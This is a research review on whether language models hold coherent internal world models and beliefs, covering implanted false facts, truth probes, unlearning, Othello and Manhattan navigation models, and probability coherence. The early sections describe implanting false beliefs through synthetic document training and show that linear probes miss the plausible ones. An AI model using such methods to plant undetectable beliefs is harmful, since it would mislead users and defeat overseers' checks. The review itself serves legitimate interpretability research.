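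Some of this apparent generality may be repetition. One model was trained on the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios. When asked to estimate tuition revenue from certain graduate programmes, it brought up invented brain scans and a hedge fund's 23 percent improvement in accuracy, both from the implanted description. The model had connected the question with the false story, which is easier than working out what would follow if the story were true. Slocum and colleagues also found that document training made models mention the implanted topics more often when answering loosely related questions. Mixing in web text reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

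### Holding up under challenge

Facts that came from a prompt often didn't hold up when the researchers told the models to question them. Facts learned from training documents mostly did, apart from some egregiously false ones. The models kept the facts from documents even when told that they had just been trained on something false, and through four turns of debate with another model. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering.

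Search results that contradicted an implanted fact made the trained models much less likely to state it. But search results supporting a false fact also swayed the original Llama model. The models seem to give a lot of weight to any authoritative text in their context, so the first result doesn't show that the implanted facts were especially shallow.

The model that learned the inverse-cube law gave inconsistent answers. Under this false law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as in Newton's law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could identify the law as false.

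On the several-stores view, solving problems and criticising text reach different records. But the model could also hold both laws in a single store and rank the new one first, as the models in Davidson and colleagues' study seemed to do with their old and new answers. In this test, the researchers told the model that the text came from a model with false beliefs and asked it what was wrong. That could lead it to reject whichever claim fitted least well with everything else it had learned.

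Much of the model's other knowledge conflicts with the inverse-cube law. Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under Newton's law, a planet's orbital period grows with its distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5, which gives Saturn about 29 years. Under an inverse-cube law, the period would grow with the square of the distance, which gives about 90 years if the Earth's year stays the same. If the model still associates Saturn with 29 years, that figure is evidence against the implanted law. The model's rejection of the law under criticism could therefore be a sign that its facts are connected, even though it didn't use those connections when solving problems.

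A useful control would be to ask the model to find the error in a text that correctly states Newton's inverse-square law. If the model "corrected" it to an inverse cube, the request might be making it reject whatever the text says. If it accepted the inverse-square law but rejected the inverse cube when a text stated that instead, asking it to find errors would seem to be a reliable way to reach the correct law.

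### Did the hidden states change too?

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false. Apart from the egregious ones, most facts passed, whether they were implanted through documents or prompts. But the model had often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged. As in the opposite-day experiment, the context can reverse a probe's classifications, so this test can't show that the model has lasting knowledge of the new fact.

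They then tried a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. They included true implanted facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents.

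With document training, the linear probe detected none of the false facts about events after the training data ended, and missed three of the five about earlier events. It detected most of the less plausible false facts. So the probe couldn't distinguish the most plausible false facts from real knowledge, at least at the layer tested.

To see what the probe was detecting, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits hidden states into features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared each feature's direction with the probe's and examined the 20 features with the largest scores, positive or negative. A feature that responds to unsubstantiated theories ranked eighth. Its score was −0.29, and the negative sign means that the feature counted against truth.

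Other features responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words about surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have been detecting the style of the text from which the model learned a fact. A distinctive trace in the hidden states therefore doesn't show that the model disbelieves the fact or keeps it in a separate store.

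### What remains after the answers change

The gravity example suggests that the correct law was still in the weights after the model had learned to use another. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, has often found that the information similarly remains. A model may stop giving an answer, but researchers can still recover it by rewording the question, reading the hidden states or training the model briefly on related material.

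If a model recovers forgotten facts after further training, that does not show it still stored them, because the training may have taught them again. Stronger evidence would be that retraining the model on half of the forgotten facts also brings back the other half, if the second half cannot be inferred from the first. Researchers should also give the same training to a model that never learned the facts and compare the results.

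Even if a model clearly recovers an unlearned fact, that doesn't show it held several records of the fact. Unlearning may only have weakened the route from one question to a single record, which a different question can still reach. To show that there were separate records, researchers would need to destroy one and find that the model could still retrieve the fact from another.

### Were the edits too crude?

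Defenders of the single-store view can object that when an edit fails to spread, the editing method may be at fault. The results from Llama support this objection. AlphaEdit failed to implant most of the facts in a usable form, but document training implanted many of the same facts in the same model. AlphaEdit's failure therefore doesn't show that Llama can't use these facts consistently.

The facts were also a poor fit for AlphaEdit, which needs a short subject and a short object. In Slocum and colleagues' example of a vote in Kansas, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't specify which amendment, but adding the missing details makes the key for the subject less precise. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

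The problem with ROME seems to be mostly how it chooses its rank-one change, rather than the simplicity of that change. When Slocum and colleagues restricted document training to rank-one updates, it worked much less well after one pass through the documents but performed strongly after ten. Those updates probably covered many matrices, though, whereas ROME changes only one.

But the success of document training is not good evidence for a single store either. The documents presented each fact in many settings and spelled out some of its consequences, so if Llama has several stores, the training could have changed all of them.

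Slocum and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. More variety made little difference to how well the model answered direct questions, but it greatly improved how well the model used the fact in other tasks and drew conclusions from it. If the model already used a single record for every task, the fact should have carried over to those tasks even without varied documents. Supporters of the single-store view can still argue that variety teaches the model more ways to reach the record, as it seemed to in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

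How a model learns a false fact can also limit where the model applies it. When Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on chats that began with an instruction to pretend that a fact was true, it stopped giving the false answer when they removed the instruction. Merely labelling documents as false had little effect, except on egregious facts. From the chats, the model apparently learned to give the false answer as part of a role, as the built-on-demand view predicts. But a model with a single store could also behave this way if the store recorded the fact as part of the pretence.

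Reversing an implanted fact could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could use varied documents to teach a model the false baking temperature, 450°F, then use only news articles to teach it the correct one, 350°F. If the model returned to 350°F in both its direct answers and its oven code, the two uses would depend on something shared. If it answered "350°F" but still wrote code for 450°F, the original training would probably have left a separate record that the correction didn't change.

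## Can a model hold an accurate map inside and still act on an incoherent one?

Researchers can check a model's entire representation of a board game or a street network because they know every possible state and every legal move. They can't do the same for a baking temperature, since nobody can list everything else in a language model that ought to agree with it.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

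In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and the model learned to predict the next one. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, it predicts a legal move in 99.94 percent of positions.

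The researchers then trained 64 probes, one per square, to tell from the hidden states whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were right only 76 to 79 percent of the time. More complex probes reached 98 percent, but as Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, they may have computed the board state themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that with these labels, linear probes were right 90.8 percent of the time in the first layer and 99.5 percent in the last.

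Because anyone can predict much of the board without working out any flips, *How High Is 0.6?* compares the linear probe with a baseline in which discs never change colour. The probe closed 92 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the hidden states must also contain the results of the flips.

Researchers can also edit the model's internal board by shifting its activations along the probe's direction for a square's new state. The model then predicts moves that are legal on the edited board, even though the input list of moves hasn't changed. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on an internal world model.

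In 2024, a group of student researchers found that Othello-GPT computes the board with many small rules instead of a general procedure. Mitchell describes one neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when a player has just taken A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. Another rule treats B4 as empty if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves. Some rules are wrong in certain positions, and some contradict each other. Mitchell compares the rules to Ptolemy's epicycles and doubts that they would adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

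The rules are compatible with the probe results because contradictory rules can add up to a consistent board. If two rules each add 2 to the score for "mine" and another adds 3 to the score for "yours", the square still comes out as "mine". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two findings by describing a model that first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. Errors should appear mainly in unusual positions, where the rules may no longer correct one another.

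### Coordinates for cities

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict landmarks' latitude and longitude from Llama 2's hidden states for the landmarks' names. They concluded that language models learn "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Word counts already give a rough map, and the map from Gurnee and Tegmark's probes put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic.

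Marcus's co-author Ernie Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and one that the probe places correctly. If the model uses the map the probe found, its answer should contain the same error. Davis strongly expected that it wouldn't, but he didn't report running the test.

A correct distance would be weaker evidence than Davis suggests, because the model may have memorised it and because the error may come from the probe rather than the model. When a linear probe can't determine whether a city is in America or Europe, the prediction that minimises its average error lies between them, in the Atlantic.

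jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, asked whether models use a globe when they think about distances. The post describes probes trained on Llama 3 8B to predict three coordinates instead of two. For latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$, these are

$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

Longitudes of 179° and −179° are at opposite edges of a flat map but next to each other on a globe. Measured straight through the Earth, the predicted locations were on average 535 miles from the true ones, compared with about 5,300 miles between two random points on the Earth's surface.

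Much of this accuracy may come from knowing which country a place is in. The test left out about 7,000 of 40,000 landmarks because the model had named the wrong country, and a probe that put every landmark at the centre of its country would often be within a few hundred miles. The post also includes no test in which the model estimates a distance, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the globe. Researchers could test this with the equivalent of editing the Othello board, by moving the hidden state for the London Eye eastwards along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's estimate of its distance from Paris changes.

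### Two tests for a model of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a start, a destination and directions such as "east, north". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. On trips it hadn't seen, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

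A model can predict only legal moves and still confuse two places. Imagine a street with three bus stops, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east. A bus starts at stop 1 and can move east (E) or west (W), but not past either end. If a model confuses stops 1 and 2 and predicts E at both, each prediction is legal, so a test of single moves finds no error. But the stops differ over two moves, since "E, E" is legal from stop 1 and would take the bus past the end of the street from stop 2.

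Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that look further ahead:

- **Compression** tests whether the model treats histories alike when they reach the same state. Both "E" and "E, E, W" end at stop 2, so the model should accept exactly the same continuations after each.
- **Distinction** tests whether the model tells different states apart. It uses continuations that are legal from one state but not the other, and that stay legal from both until the last move. For stop 1 against stop 2, these are "E, E", "E, W, E, E" and so on. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after a history ending at stop 1 and rejects after one ending at stop 2.

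A model that gets "E, E" right but accepts "E, W, E, E" from both stops has a recall of 50 percent if the test ends after four moves. A separate precision score penalises the model for making distinctions that don't exist on the real street. In the Manhattan tests, a model counted as accepting a continuation if it gave each direction a probability above 1 percent.

The table compares these scores with those of a linear probe for the taxi's current intersection. For the last two columns, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen direction with the legal direction it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination. All figures are percentages.

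| Training routes | Next direction legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 66 | 6 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 64 | 4 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models trained on shortest routes could hardly recover from a detour. Judging by the size of the training set, a shortest route had about 38 directions. If each direction has a 1 percent chance of becoming a detour, about 32 percent of routes will have at least one ($1 - 0.99^{38}$). The first model failed on 34 percent of routes, so a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

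Its low distinction score may have another explanation. A model trained only on shortest routes gets no examples of legal but wasteful turns, so it may give such turns a probability below 1 percent even if it represents the streets correctly. The test would then count the model's bias toward short routes as an error in its map.

That explanation doesn't work for the model trained on random walks, which scored only 50 percent on the compression test. But the test is strict. For each pair of histories, it samples 30 continuations, each running to the end of the route, and the pair fails if even one doesn't match. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 percent chance of a mismatch, about half the pairs would fail. When the researchers checked only the next direction, this model scored 100 percent.

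Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. Some streets on the resulting map headed east despite being labelled northwest, and others would need flyovers. About a fifth of the model's routes were invalid, but when the researchers randomly corrupted the same share of correct routes, the map drawn from those was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes therefore weren't just random slips, although the false streets were added in drawing the map and needn't exist anywhere in the model.

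The model represented the taxi's position accurately, but this did not guarantee consistent directions. The conflict is weaker than the one in this section's title, because the probe detects which intersection the taxi has reached, and a driver can know that without knowing which streets lead to the destination. Nobody found an accurate street map inside the model that it failed to use.

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to two Othello models. The model trained on random games scored 98 percent on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of the championship model's own moves, its share of fully legal games fell from 100 to 5 percent. The model with more varied training did better, as did the models that read several versions of each biography.

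Changing what a model predicts may also help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several steps ahead. Hidden states for routes with the same goal and next position became more alike, but the training could create false shortcuts. In a toy example with the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that never appeared in the data. They report that adding a training signal that ties predictions to the model's later hidden states reduced such shortcuts and made routes in Manhattan more robust.

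### What a model assumes about a new task

An evaluation can also teach a model a new task from a few examples and see how it fills in the rest. In Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the researchers used this approach on a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

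$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to find a formula that matched them, and it returned a different wrong one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

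The five formulas don't show that the model has five laws, although Vafa and colleagues say that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The program always returns some formula, so it would also return a different one for each sample if the model's force predictions were mostly noise.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the original model's data was encoded. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. They trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that the models learned to correct small errors. What these models represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 (1 is perfect) and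 the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

A model can predict orbits from a coherent description of motion other than Newton's. Kepler accurately described the planets' paths as ellipses without knowing the law of gravity, and a model that also represented orbits as ellipses predicted distant positions better than one that represented forces. So failing a test for Newton's law doesn't show that a model has only disconnected rules.

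The discovery of Newtonian forces is less impressive than the high score suggests. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet with acceleration $a$ moves according to

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

A model that accurately predicts the next position, $r_{t+1}$, from only the current and previous positions, $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$, has already more or less computed the acceleration, and therefore the force. Liu and colleagues also used only probes and did not test whether changing the represented force would change the predicted orbit.

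Vafa and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Othello models on new tasks. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, taught models some of the labels, and checked whether different move orders that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. But on the more natural task of telling which colour had more discs, the trained transformer got 95.6 percent right and the untrained one 75.4 percent. The trained transformer's hidden states apparently contained useful information about the board, but also other information, such as the order of moves, that it could use to learn arbitrary labels.

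### Two worlds in one model

Most of these models learned a single world, so they can't show how one model would hold several. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained small transformers on pairs of games. One pair was Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

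A probe trained on one game could edit the model's board representation in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. The two representations differed mainly for squares where the rules were likely to disagree. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 determined which rules the model followed. After openings that were legal in both games, Othello-only moves received 48 percent of the probability the model gave to next moves legal in just one game. Steering the circuit changed that share to 68 or 1 percent, depending on the direction. The model used a mostly shared board for both games and handled conflicts between their rules separately.

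When the other game was very different, with players deleting trapped discs instead of flipping them, the model settled on one game early. On long openings that were legal in both games, a probe recovered the Othello board with 99 percent accuracy but the other board with only 67 percent. Such openings almost never occurred in training, so representing both boards would rarely have helped the model.

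Another pair had identical rules but different tokens for the squares, like two languages describing the same world. The probe directions for the two versions were almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.03. After the best rotation, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence of shared, abstract structure. It could equally mean that the model has two separate boards of the same shape, since an edit along one version's directions would presumably have little effect on the other.

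### From toy worlds to general-purpose models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven language models trained to predict Othello moves, including Llama 2 and Mistral, so larger, general-purpose architectures can learn to represent the board. But the exact failure rates of a small taxi model are weak evidence about a chat model, which learns about Manhattan from guidebooks, addresses and stories as well as directions, and can write out its reasoning.

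The tests themselves carry over more easily. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the order completely. For the compression test, they gave it two sets of clues that left the same orders possible and asked whether each of five further statements could be true. It gave matching answers to all five in only 21 percent of cases. If the five comparisons were independent, that score would mean it matched on about 73 percent of individual comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Requiring all five answers to match therefore explains much of the low score, but not all of it. GPT-4 is now old, and this result may not hold for current models.

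In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the gravitational force, without saying that these were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The calculation is simple for anyone who recognises the inverse-square law, because the masses stay the same and one force value is enough to work out the missing constant. All three models could presumably have stated that law if asked. Repeating the test with the values labelled as forces would show whether the models failed to recognise that the law applied or failed to use it.

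## Do a model's answers fit a single set of beliefs?

A taxi model can predict one legal turn after another and still imply a street map that couldn't exist. A language model's answers can fail in a similar way. Suppose a model states these three things in separate conversations:

- The Elbe is longer than the Loire.
- The Loire is longer than the Rhine.
- The Rhine is longer than the Elbe.

These three answers can't all be true, because the Elbe would then have to be longer than itself. Checking them in pairs wouldn't reveal the contradiction, because any two could be true together.

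Let $B$ be everything the model holds about the world, by whatever method anyone reaches it. $B$ is globally consistent if there is at least one way the world could be, $w$, that makes all of it true:

$$\exists w\ \forall b \in B:\ b \text{ is true in } w$$

A test of pairs checks only that both claims in each pair are true in some $w$, which can differ from pair to pair, and each pair of river claims needs a different ranking of the rivers. Testing larger groups has the same problem. If a model ranked 100 rivers in a circle, each longer than the next, any 99 of its claims could be true together, but not all 100. One contradictory group therefore proves inconsistency, but small groups that pass can't prove consistency, however many there are. Proving consistency requires a description of a world in which every claim is true, such as a list of river lengths that fits every comparison.

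This standard can be too strict for plain statements. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it is sensible to say of each ticket that it will lose, yet those 1,000 statements can't all be true. Many researchers therefore ask models for probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single distribution $\mu$ over possible worlds produces all of them:

$$p(b) = \sum_{w:\ b \text{ is true in } w} \mu(w)$$

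Checking a model's answers in pairs isn't enough here either. Suppose three people vote yes or no, and a model gives each pair of people an 80 percent chance of disagreeing. At most two of the three pairs can disagree, so the three chances can't add up to more than 200 percent, but the model's add up to 240 percent.

### Many models and no rule for switching

In *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, David Manheim compares language models to improvising actors and argues that coherence depends on knowing which model of the world to use. For example, a physics student might be given an object's mass, volume, temperature, velocity and position, and asked for the energy of its impact. A good student recognises a ballistics problem and ignores the irrelevant numbers, while a weaker one looks for any equation that contains some of the quantities given.

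In a language model, by contrast, the wording of a prompt suggests a character, and the model continues as that character would. It may, for example, invent a journal reference where a scholar would cite one. To illustrate the blurred boundary between fantasy and physics, Manheim points out that a model can discuss the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter novels. A physicist replied that GPT-3.5's answer had explicitly placed bludgers in the Harry Potter universe, and that a physicist would answer in much the same way. The reply seems right, since applying real mechanics to a fictional ball doesn't require confusing fiction with reality.

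The invented references are weak evidence too. Manheim himself suspects that they would mostly disappear if a model chose its words by considering the next 50 tokens together instead of one at a time. If he is right, the fault is in how the model produces text, and what it has learned could still be coherent. Judgments that conflict even when the model only has to give a number would be better evidence for his view.

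### Do the probabilities add up?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked for such numbers about 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and being cold. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probability of each event and of several combinations, then put the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

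$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

All four models were incoherent, and their errors resembled people's. Sums that added more probabilities than they subtracted were further above zero. The larger model in each family had sums closer to zero.

Incoherent answers don't always come from incoherent beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation from psychology in which a person or model has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$, draws $N$ samples from it, and combines them with a prior of strength $k$ that pulls the answer towards 50 percent:

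$$\text{average answer} = \frac{N\theta + k}{N + 2k}$$

If the underlying probabilities for the three terms in the sum above are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, they are consistent and the sum is zero. With $N = 8$ and $k = 1$, the answers become 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, and the sum is 0.10. A biased reading of a coherent store can therefore produce inconsistent answers, as the single-store view assumes. But the errors don't prove that there is a coherent store, because a program that answered "50 percent" to everything would also produce a positive sum.

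These models are now old. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent ones on questions with the relevant records in the prompt. In one example, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. The model answers each question in a separate conversation, and its answers should obey

$$P(\text{close}) = P(\text{careful})\,P(\text{close} \mid \text{careful}) + P(\text{careless})\,P(\text{close} \mid \text{careless})$$

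The correct values give $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$, but a model with incorrect values is still coherent if they fit the equation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9.

The other models did worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average, but the gaps behaved differently when Potash reworded the questions. GLM's mostly varied around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's varied around other values, which suggests a lasting conflict between its judgments. The models' errors also had no common direction, unlike those Zhu and Griffiths found.

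One violation by DeepSeek V4-Pro is easy to follow. The prompt gave results for 300 batteries, 54 percent of them from an older production line. Among slowly charged batteries, 79.1 percent from the older line and 38.6 percent from the newer one had kept most of their capacity. The model gave all of these figures correctly. They imply that if someone charged a randomly chosen battery slowly, whichever line it came from, its chance of keeping most of its capacity would be

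$$0.54 \times 0.791 + 0.46 \times 0.386 = 0.605$$

But when asked for this chance directly, the model answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians actually charged slowly. Of those batteries, 71 percent came from the older line. The model seems to have answered a different question, so even a clear violation like this may not reveal conflicting beliefs about batteries.

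GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from the values its other answers implied (measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$). So when its answers were wrong, they were usually wrong in matching ways. Across the seven models, most of the error came from prompts that described chances with words like "usually". GPT-6.1 Sol probably assigned similar numbers to these words in every conversation. This suggests that its errors, like GPT-4o's repeated mistakes, have a common source, though here the source is how the model interprets words rather than a belief about the world.

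### Separate conversations and a single one

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked models for forecasts without supplying records, so they had to rely more on what they had learned. One question was whether an upcoming Spider-Man film would score at least 95 percent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The researchers tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 100 percent, whether a narrower event ever got a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability.

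Someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against a model whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A bettor who used those probabilities as prices would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together always return 1, and so would lose 0.10 whichever outcome happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

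When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B had a violation in only one of 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations lack a "persistent common representation".

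The results don't establish that. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.6 can get 0.4 just by subtracting from 1. Totals of 101 and 150 percent also both count as violations, so a high violation rate could come from small random errors in reading a single set of beliefs. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers would help separate noise from lasting conflict. The models in Potash's study also answered in separate conversations, and the best of them were nearly coherent. The evidence in their prompts may explain why, although the two studies used different models and measures.

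Beliefs should also fit together before and after new evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' updates with the ones that Bayes' rule requires. For example, a model might give a diagnosis a 30 percent chance and expect a positive test in 80 percent of patients who have the disease and 20 percent of those who don't. After a positive test, its probability should be

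$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

Some ways of giving a model evidence led to nearly this kind of update. Others led it to use a learned shortcut, but the shortcuts often gave better results on the task. If the model in the example said 80 percent and that worked better than 63, at least one of its earlier numbers was probably wrong, and it must have used something better when it judged the evidence directly. This could mean the model has two stores, or one store whose contents it converts poorly into numbers. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models tend to update more coherently.

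### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder therefore asked instead whether a single degree of belief can predict many of a model's answers.

They represent a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a number $z$ between 0 and 1, which nobody observes directly. When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers scatter around $z$. When prompt $j$ asks for a decision, the chance that the model chooses yes is given by

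$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where logit turns a probability into log-odds. Each prompt has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which stay the same for every case, while $z$ changes from case to case. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. With $\alpha_j = 2.2$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the model says yes half the time when $z$ is 0.25, 10 percent of the time when it is 0.1 and 90 percent of the time when it is 0.5.

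The study covers three domains, with 500 cases in each. In one, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, once as a number, once on a verbal scale and once as a range. In another, they asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other 12, they asked for decisions under four thresholds, each framed in three ways. For example, they framed a 20 percent threshold as an instruction to screen at that probability, as a statement that a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary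 screening, and as a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. The bet is worth taking when $4p > 1 - p$, or when the probability of disease, $p$, is above 20 percent.

They fitted the formula on some of the cases. For new cases, they estimated $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, meaning they put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. When fitted on two framings, such as thresholds and costs, the formula still accurately predicted the best models' decisions about bets, a framing it hadn't been fitted to, but its accuracy fell more for the weaker models.

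Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. If a model used one assessment of a patient when it reported a probability and a very different one when it bet, the second number should have helped. This is good evidence that the model doesn't have separate stores that disagree about these cases, but separate stores with similar contents would give the same result.

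The success may also come partly from the patients' notes rather than from a shared belief. If 16 doctors each answered one of the prompts, nearly all of them would consider an elderly patient with diabetes a higher risk than a healthy young one. A single number per patient would then predict many of their answers, even though the doctors shared only the notes and no belief. We could measure this effect by predicting one model's decisions from a different model's probabilities. If that worked almost as well, $z$ would mostly describe the patient.

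### Framing and reasoning

A model's answers can conflict even when a single number, $z$, predicts them. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent probability that a patient has a disease, but rejects a bet that gains two points if the patient has it and loses one otherwise. These answers conflict because the bet is worth taking at any probability above 33 percent. If the model rejects all such bets until $z$ reaches 0.7, the formula can still predict its decisions, because $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ adjust to the prompt.

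Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, though risk aversion could also explain this. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models, came closest to the thresholds it was told to use. The weaker models' conflicts fit the single-store view fairly well, since the framings seem to share a belief and the distortion comes from turning it into a decision.

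Reasoning can change the belief itself. For 30 cases in each domain, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between passages. That share doesn't show how widely the answers varied, since it could be the same whether they ranged from 19 to 21 percent or from 10 to 90. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when they used answers given after the same passage, though answers given after a different passage still had some predictive value. So part of the belief seems to come from the weights and the case, and part from reasoning that the model produces on the spot, as the built-on-demand view predicts.

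All 16 outputs in the study come from prompting, so the results don't show whether the models' hidden states contain the same beliefs. The models also judge each case from information in the prompt, and every unknown has only two possible values. The results therefore don't show whether a model would give the same birth date in an answer and in an essay.

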